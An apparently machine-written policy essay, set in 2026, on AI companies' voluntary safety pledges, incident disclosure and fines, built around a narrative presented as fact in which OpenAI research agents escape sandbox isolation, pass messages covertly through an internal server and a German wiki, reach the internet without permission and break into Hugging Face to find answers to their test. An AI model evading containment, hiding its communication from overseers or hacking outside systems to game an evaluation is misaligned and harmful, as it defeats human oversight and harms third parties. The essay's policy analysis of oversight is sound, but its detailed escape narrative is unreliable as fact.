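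Promises can also help a company avoid extra rules. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to California asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have left OpenAI with fewer sets of rules to follow, but California would have given up the chance to ask for more.

The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A customer that can't test a model's safety itself, such as a bank, may find some comfort in a pledge its supplier has signed.

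### The four agreements

The Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023, from eight more companies that September and from Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-made content, report on their models' abilities, study harms to society and use AI on problems such as climate change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available. It therefore exempted existing models such as GPT-4.

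The commitments that Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own level. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would eventually have to back it up. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Seoul commitments lacked the whistleblower protections that most later frameworks include.

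The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, differs from the other three agreements because it is backed by a law, the AI Act. Companies may decline to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show another way that they comply with the Act. When the Commission sets a fine under the Act, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
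|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Apple and Nvidia | 20 companies, including three from China | Most large Western developers, but not Meta; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Main promise | Test models, secure them and report on them | Publish a safety framework and halt if risks are intolerable | Follow detailed rules on transparency, copyright and safety | Set up four layers of control |
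| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though the public can read the frameworks | The EU's AI Office | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Penalty | None | None | Fines for breaching the AI Act, not for leaving the code | None |

President Trump's accord of 29 September 2026 responds to the summer's hacking incidents. In the first of its four layers, a company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and attempts to get into computer systems. In the second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. In the third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

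These layers might have helped the two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring went only to executives. Under the accord, a board committee should hear from the teams that run the controls, so such a warning would have a better chance of reaching directors who were not responsible for shipping the model on time. But the accord, which Trump has called "morally binding", does not specify what the committee must do with a warning. Mondaq adds that it sets no qualifications for auditors, requires no publication of their findings and puts no agency in charge of compliance.

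The companies made their promises a little more precise at a White House meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date. The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has acted, but not how well.

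### How companies kept their earlier promises

To find out whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently looked for public evidence dated before 2025 and gave one point for each indicator the company satisfied. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

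The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest marks were for labelling AI-made content, but these were inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically.

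A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Companies may also have earned high scores for things they would have done without the pledge. Every company reported its models' abilities, for example, which also helps to advertise the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

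Companies were slower to keep their central promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also showed Nvidia without a framework, but Nvidia has since published one.

Companies that did publish frameworks often committed themselves to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed.

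Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry will do badly against standards that older ones took decades to develop. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the gap therefore comes from companies not adopting measures that a competitor has already promised to take. The grades cover only what companies wrote down, so a company could behave better or worse than its document describes.

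Two companies weakened their frameworks while the researchers were grading them. In February 2025 xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped the promise and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind began allowing itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. If every developer reasoned this way, each could match the least careful rival, and all of them could become less safe. Neither company clearly explained its changes.

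### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set conditional rules. If a model reached a dangerous level of ability, in biology for example, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause development if they were not ready.

The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards called ASL-3, which included filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the filters would have been easier to evade without something like the policy, because it gave busy teams across the company a shared goal. He is defending his own idea and his employer, but he also acknowledges drawbacks. For example, he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from routine security.

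On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pausing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by hostile states is now one of the recommendations. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports also cover models that it uses only internally, if it thinks they pose significant extra risks.

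Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the danger was low, but it could not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models appeared before the trials finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and no company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund add that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have forced a pause.

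Critics objected mainly that people had relied on the promise. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were very clear. The old policy had an escape clause in case a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards, but it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. One critic, in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. An essay in Just Security accused Anthropic of having "gutted" its main safeguard and called for independent bodies with the power to make binding decisions.

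Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. That is a good defence of what Anthropic did in 2026, but a weaker one of how its staff had described the policy before. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom thezvi quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable but that Anthropic should still answer for breaking its promise. The company never had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so nobody can know what it would have done. But it removed its most expensive commitment because of competition, and the only immediate consequence was criticism.

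### From safety frameworks to SB 53

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that promises can lead to law. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments spread the practice, and California's SB 53 then required it of large developers. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 only a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code contain similar requirements. Lawmakers could copy documents that already existed, and companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

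California's SB 53 made compulsory what the leading developers already did, but it does not require any company to pause, which was the part they found hardest. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment, and nothing in SB 53 prevented that. In this case, voluntary practice seems to have set both the minimum and the maximum that the law required.

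SB 53 still improves on a voluntary promise. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so xAI and Google DeepMind could not lawfully repeat their unexplained changes. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues warn, however, that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and it is very hard to show that a company broke its word if it wrote only that it "may consider" a measure. Anthropic also meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A company could therefore make its strongest promises outside the document that the state enforces.

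The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but more than three years later Congress has passed no such law. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety a few months after the first companies signed, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

### The accord as a substitute for regulation

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump has resisted calls for new AI rules and told reporters at the signing of the accord that companies should police themselves. The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails in Washington, senators who want a law will have to explain why the accord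 is not enough.

The accord was also a step back from the administration's earlier plans. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction. In August officials met the largest AI companies to discuss rules for frontier models, but Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the details stayed secret. Negotiating in this way gives large developers, but not smaller companies or the public, a say in the standard.

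The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Mondaq's analysis suggests that Congress could do this by making the controls, the audits and the board committee compulsory, and by letting regulators decide who qualifies as an independent auditor. By then, the companies would have shown whether the system works and what it costs.

Little direct evidence shows that the accord has weakened demand for a law. Congress had not passed one before September either, so its inaction since then is weak evidence of any effect. The history of SB 53 suggests that lawmakers who already want to legislate can copy the text of companies' promises, but that the promises do not create that desire. California's legislature had tried to regulate frontier AI before it made frameworks compulsory, whereas the president who obtained the accord says he prefers self-policing.

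### Overriding the states

Developers' promises would matter much more if federal politicians cancelled state laws without replacing them with anything comparable. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden most of the main state laws, though the company promised to rewrite it.

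OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national one. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the June 2026 plan in which OpenAI set out the idea. If the national law were a minimum, California could still go further when a new danger appeared, but if it were the only permitted standard, states would have to wait for Congress to act again. If Congress overrode the states and adopted only something like the accord, developers would no longer face SB 53's fines or its duty to report incidents.

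### OpenAI and the four California bills

In September 2026 OpenAI seemed to change sides. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, it called for mandatory national rules, argued that the situation demanded "more than voluntary commitments" and endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and SB 1119 protects young people who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 would require makers of custom DNA to screen orders according to federal standards.

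The endorsements came too late to affect the bills' text, because the legislature had finished its session on 31 August and only the governor's decision remained. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, according to ThePrint, and SB 1119 the next day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). OpenAI had already indicated its support for SB 1119, and AB 1864 mostly puts duties on other companies. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI could do.

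In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). This is better evidence that the company had changed its mind, although an expert whom *Fortune* consulted questioned its motives. One proposed rule would require developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into during testing. It would fill a likely gap in SB 53's reporting duty, and it would have applied to OpenAI's own intrusion into Hugging Face.

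OpenAI signed the White House accord less than three weeks after calling for more than voluntary commitments. The two positions can be consistent, since Lehane had written that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, not replace them. But OpenAI risks little by supporting both while Congress is not about to pass anything. It would show its intentions more clearly by backing a strict federal bill before the bill was certain to pass. Its position also changed more because of an accident and the rapid improvement of its models than because of its experience of keeping promises, so the change only partly supports the idea that pledges gradually lead companies to accept law.

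### Treating a broken promise as deception

American consumer law may allow officials to enforce some promises without new legislation from Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. It has long used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even when no law required those policies. In 2012 it placed Facebook under a binding order for this reason, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so most of its financial leverage comes from its power to fine repeat violations.

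Nike's experience suggests that the rule can reach beyond ordinary advertising. The company answered critics of its contractors' factories in press releases and letters. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's consumer laws, alleging that Nike's statements were false. Nike claimed the full protection of free speech, but in 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that the statements were commercial speech, which governments may regulate more tightly. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. An AI developer's public claims about its safety testing look fairly similar to Nike's statements about the factories.

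The theory works best against false statements about the present. If a signatory of the accord told customers in January 2027 that an outside auditor was checking its controls, and it had not hired one, the case would be simple. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because a company can honestly intend to keep it and later change its mind. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment before the commitment had been triggered, which would make deception difficult to prove. A claimant would also have to show that the statement mattered to customers. A bank might well choose a supplier because of its safety policy, but most people who ask a chatbot for recipes have probably never read one.

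Enforcement could also encourage developers to promise less. Google DeepMind used to say it would update its safety arguments as it learned more about the dangers, but now says only that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary, which is a commitment it can hardly break. A law that specifies what a framework must contain avoids this problem better than a law against deception, which applies only to what a company chooses to say.

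The FTC might be reluctant to act against companies for breaking an accord that the president negotiated. State attorneys general could act without the FTC, under their own states' consumer laws, but they would still need evidence of what happened inside the company. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so the evidence would probably have to come from a whistleblower, a lawsuit or an official demand for documents.

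## Whether outsiders can see enough to judge

Like prosecutors, investors, customers, rivals and the public need evidence from inside a developer, and the developer usually decides what they get. The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best available test of how much outsiders can learn, because OpenAI later published dates for both what its agents did and what its staff noticed.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

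In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in isolated computer environments and denied many of them internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents began using an internal server as a message board on 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

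On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the server, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI's technical report records this advice but not the reasons for it. The mistake was harder to see at the time, because a test of hacking is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking.

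The server failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The next day responders found signs of an intruder with administrator powers and took the server offline. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. The people who decided whether testing was safe therefore lacked necessary information that the company already had.

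The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test, and they downloaded four private collections of its code. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or yet knew that they had.

### How everybody else found out

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible, and told the public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

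On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its internal systems. Staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker by finding these passwords and keys. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own evidence, so it might well have identified OpenAI without help.

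| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Agents were exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | A hacking test was causing suspicious activity on the internal network |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident leaders | An intruder had administrator control of an internal server |
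| By 16 July | Hugging Face, then the police and the public | An unusually automated attacker had broken into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers |
| 21 July | The public, including investors | OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June |

Regulators did not learn much sooner than the public. European officials say OpenAI told them first, but OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, so they can have had little more than a day's notice. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A US House subcommittee then had to request a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general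 told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

Investors had no public source before the announcement of 21 July. Companies listed in the United States must generally disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was still private.

OpenAI took about 55 days after its first observation to understand what had happened, and then one day to tell the public. Most of the delay therefore came from failing to recognise a warning, which a rule requiring prompt disclosure would do little to fix. The public waited much longer for the information most damaging to OpenAI. It learned only on 26 August, three months after the first observation, that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings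 before its agents broke out*).

### Who controls the information

Outsiders have four main ways to learn about a developer's unreleased models. The developer has a good deal of control over all of them.

| Source | Who decides what outsiders see | Main gap in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | The developer | The early warnings stayed private until late August |
| Compulsory incident reports | Legislators, though the developer must first recognise an incident | State laws may not have required a report |
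| Government testing institutes | The developer, where testing is voluntary | OpenAI never meant to release the main model |
| Outside evaluators given access | The developer, through its agreement with them | Their review covered only one week |

### What OpenAI chose to publish

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed questions that outsiders could not yet answer, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, how it had detected the break-in, and how long detection had taken. OpenAI's 37-page technical report later answered all three, and none of the answers was flattering. A voluntary report can therefore be informative even when the facts embarrass the company.

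But OpenAI chose the report's subject as well as its date. The report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI was still separately reviewing how its staff had responded to the warnings. To judge the company and not just its models, outsiders would need to know why the on-call staff let the test continue and why nobody told the incident leaders about the message board.

OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in, but not the observation in May, the alarm in June or the response on 5 July. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that METR said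 this was not a full investigation of the causes.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, had to rely on much the same evidence. Its report, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and response, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it concluded that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for pooling reports internationally.

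Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for treating the break-in mainly as a failure of the models. They argue that it was also a failure of corporate oversight for which a company could be liable. This criticism is only partly fair. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, though it called the agents' misaligned goals the more serious concern. The evidence also favoured that emphasis, because OpenAI had published many extracts from its agents' reasoning and very little of its managers' reasoning.

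Company reports also leave out whatever the company has not noticed. When OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as another message board, outside researchers found out before OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A lack of reports from other developers doesn't prove that their models caused no incidents. Anthropic and Meta reported theirs only after searching their records, and a company that doesn't search may miss incidents of its own.

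PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has said the industry has no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour. Without one, nobody can easily tell whether OpenAI disclosed more than its rivals because its models behaved worse or because it was more open.

### When the law requires a report

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and their laws define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, and Hugging Face's losses probably did not qualify. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

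Each part of the fourth category is open to argument. The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it. KQED reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They think the last requirement is the hardest to meet, since an intrusion that injured nobody falls far short of a catastrophe. To know whether the law required a report, an official would often need the full facts that the report is supposed to provide.

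A broader definition would still leave open when the deadline starts. If the duty had applied and OpenAI's discovery dated from the alarm of 27 June, a 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired on 30 June. That was 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and officials might have asked OpenAI to stop the test. California's 15 days would have run out on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If discovery dated from 20 July instead, when OpenAI understood what had happened, neither deadline would have helped Hugging Face. A useful law would therefore have to cover unexplained warning signs, such as an agent getting onto the internet without permission, as well as confirmed accidents.

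This would produce many more reports, most of them about trivial events. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping each report short at first and asking for details later if officials want them. They also suggest that developers report periodically on models used internally. Officials with the expertise to read the reports could then notice a pattern in events that staff had dismissed individually. The state laws currently require little more than a date and a brief summary.

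The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach was never on the market, so the EU's reporting duty may have a similar gap. OpenAI did file a report with the European Commission about the German wiki.

An investigator with legal powers, such as the European Commission, can ask for what a company left out of its account. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September as part of a wider inquiry into its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and misled the public. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI may have to hand over the internal messages behind the decision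 of 27 June, but only many months later and only because the accident had already happened.

### Government testing institutes

A government institute can test a model without relying on the developer's description of it. Britain has the AI Security Institute and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both employ technical specialists and, as parts of government, can more easily consult intelligence agencies about hackers and weapons than a private evaluator can. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, then under a different name, access to major new models before and after release.

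These arrangements are voluntary, as is the scheme President Trump ordered in June 2026 for examining frontier models. Anthropic let the British institute test an earlier Mythos model but decided not to submit Mythos 5.1, and the institute had no power to insist. A developer may have a good reason to withhold a model, but outsiders cannot easily tell that from a wish to avoid a bad result.

Voluntary access may also affect what the testers say. An institute that publishes a harsh assessment has to consider whether the developer will send it the next model. A legal right to test would remove this worry and treat all developers alike, whereas officials now learn the most about the companies that cooperate most.

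Compulsory pre-release testing would not cover models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. That model was a research prototype with no release date, so OpenAI would have had no deadline for submitting it. To test such a model, an institute would need access during training, or at least before the developer ran it with its usual safeguards switched off.

### Evaluators inside the company

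Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei promised to admit to Anthropic, are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They can read alerts as they arrive, talk to the staff who handle them, and see models the company never intends to sell. On 27 June, an embedded evaluator might have connected the alarm with what another team had seen in May.

That depends on colleagues telling the evaluator about both events, and OpenAI's own leaders did not have all the information. An evaluator can also get used to false alarms, as employees do. But an outsider does not have to meet a launch date and will not lose a promotion for delaying a test. In October 2026, METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, after testing that monitoring from inside the company.

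Independence is harder to arrange than access. The developer decides whom to admit, which systems they may see and whether to invite them back. METR and Redwood could have reported honestly on the week they examined and still told readers nothing about the six weeks before it. Evaluators would be much more useful if they could choose the questions, or if they could publish without the company's approval, except for details that would help attackers. A fixed term would stop a developer from ending the arrangement after the first critical report. Employees also need to be free to talk to evaluators, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in September may have made other staff more cautious.

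### Looking and stopping

Suppose an embedded evaluator had concluded on 27 June that the hacking test was too dangerous. The evaluator could have warned the on-call staff, then the executives and perhaps the board, and also the public if they had the right to publish. But the test would have continued until somebody at OpenAI agreed to stop it. A supervisor with power over internal testing could have ordered OpenAI to stop, and the company could have faced a penalty if it refused.

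California's and New York's AI laws do not give officials this power. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but may not be able to if the model never reaches the market. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit would therefore have no one to alert who has clear authority over internal tests.

It is probably better to give the evaluator the right to contact a public supervisor at once, without asking the developer first, than the power to stop a test directly. An evaluator who can approve or forbid the company's work becomes partly responsible for it, and may be reluctant to admit later that an approved test was unsafe. The developer would also have a strong reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

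OpenAI has changed its procedure in this direction. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff should pause when in doubt, whereas on 27 June the test continued. But OpenAI can relax the rule whenever it likes, and outsiders might not find out.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. A description of a software flaw helps attackers until somebody fixes it, and an account of how a company trained its model helps competitors. Each extra person with access to an unreleased model is also someone a thief could bribe or deceive.

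The Hugging Face case suggests that these reasons justify less secrecy than developers might claim. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the first flaw on 6 July. It worked with JFrog on fixes and published an extensive technical account on 26 August, withholding the name of one affected organisation. The facts most useful for judging OpenAI were much less sensitive than the ones it published. Knowing that a team had seen forbidden internet access in May, or that staff had let a test continue in June, would not help anyone break into a computer.

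The risk of theft is a better argument against sending models to many outside testers than against embedded evaluators, who can work on the developer's premises and machines. Embedded evaluators somewhat increase the number of people with access, but the developer can vet them and record what they do, as it can with its own staff.

Legal secrecy is a harder problem because OpenAI's outside lawyers were involved in the response, and the security company CrowdStrike assisted them. American companies often arrange investigations through lawyers, partly because this can keep some findings out of later lawsuits. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the arrangement to hide anything, but victims and attorneys general may struggle to get whatever the lawyers' experts wrote.

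Confidential reporting solves part of the problem. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules to protect companies' secrets and more freedom for governments to pass reports to officials who can use them. They criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of assessments of internal models, and point out that the EU can exchange confidential information with countries that sign suitable agreements. Such reports help supervisors but don't inform customers, investors or the public. A law could require companies to publish the dates, the harm and the decisions they took, while letting them give technical details only to officials.

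Developers can also object that openness attracts punishment. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. A company may have many known incidents because it is careless or because it searches for them thoroughly, and an outsider who sees only the total can't tell which.

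American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The reports help airlines prevent accidents, but protecting pilots from penalties also gives up some accountability. AI companies could receive similar protection for near misses that they report quickly, which would make it less risky for them to look for problems. They would lose that protection if they hid or ignored a warning.

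## Whether the penalties are large enough to change decisions

Officials may learn exactly what a developer did wrong and still impose a penalty so small that the company would do the same again. Economists usually compare what a company gains by breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. Let G be the gain, p the chance that somebody catches and penalises the company, F the fine, and L its other losses, such as customers who leave. The penalty deters the company only if

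p × (F + L) > G.

### A $300 million shortcut

A large developer could plausibly earn an extra $300 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model a month early. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. A new model that raised its sales by 5% would bring in nearly $300 million more in the first month, before costs.

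Suppose a developer would gain $300 million by breaking a rule. A fine of $1 million would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. A fine of $1.2 billion would deter it if the chance of having to pay were more than one quarter, because the expected fine would then exceed $300 million. If being fined would also lose the developer $600 million of business, a chance of more than one sixth would be enough.

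But p may be quite low, because several things have to happen before a company pays. If there is a 50% chance that outsiders notice the skipped tests, a 50% chance that officials then bring a case, and a 50% chance that the case succeeds, p is 12.5%. The expected cost of the $1.2 billion fine is then $150 million, half of what the developer gains.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data protection law. In its example, a company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk losing 3.5 billion rupees in fines and reputational damage. Compliance is worthwhile once the chance of that loss reaches just under 3%, so the paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. This is right when compliance is cheap, but the size of the fine also matters a great deal if complying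 means delaying a valuable model.

Legislators could make up for poor detection with much larger fines. A 5% chance of a $7 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 50% chance of a $700 million fine, but a developer penalised by mistake would pay ten times as much. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) simulates applicants who may cheat and a firm that audits them. Replacing audits with harsher punishment deterred cheats equally well, but beyond a certain point it left society worse off because of the harm to honest applicants. Mistaken penalties are likely in AI safety, where the standards are vague, so better detection is probably worth its cost.

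### California's limit and the EU's

The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic takes in that much revenue every eight minutes. OpenAI takes in the same amount about every 13 minutes, based on the $10 billion in third-quarter revenue reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of $10 million, but legislators reduced this to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

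Fines for several violations could add up, but it would take 300 maximum fines of $1 million each to cancel a $300 million gain. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

The AI Act's maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller companies can owe a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe 30% of it. The law firm Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group, which would include Google's advertising business. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in roughly $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

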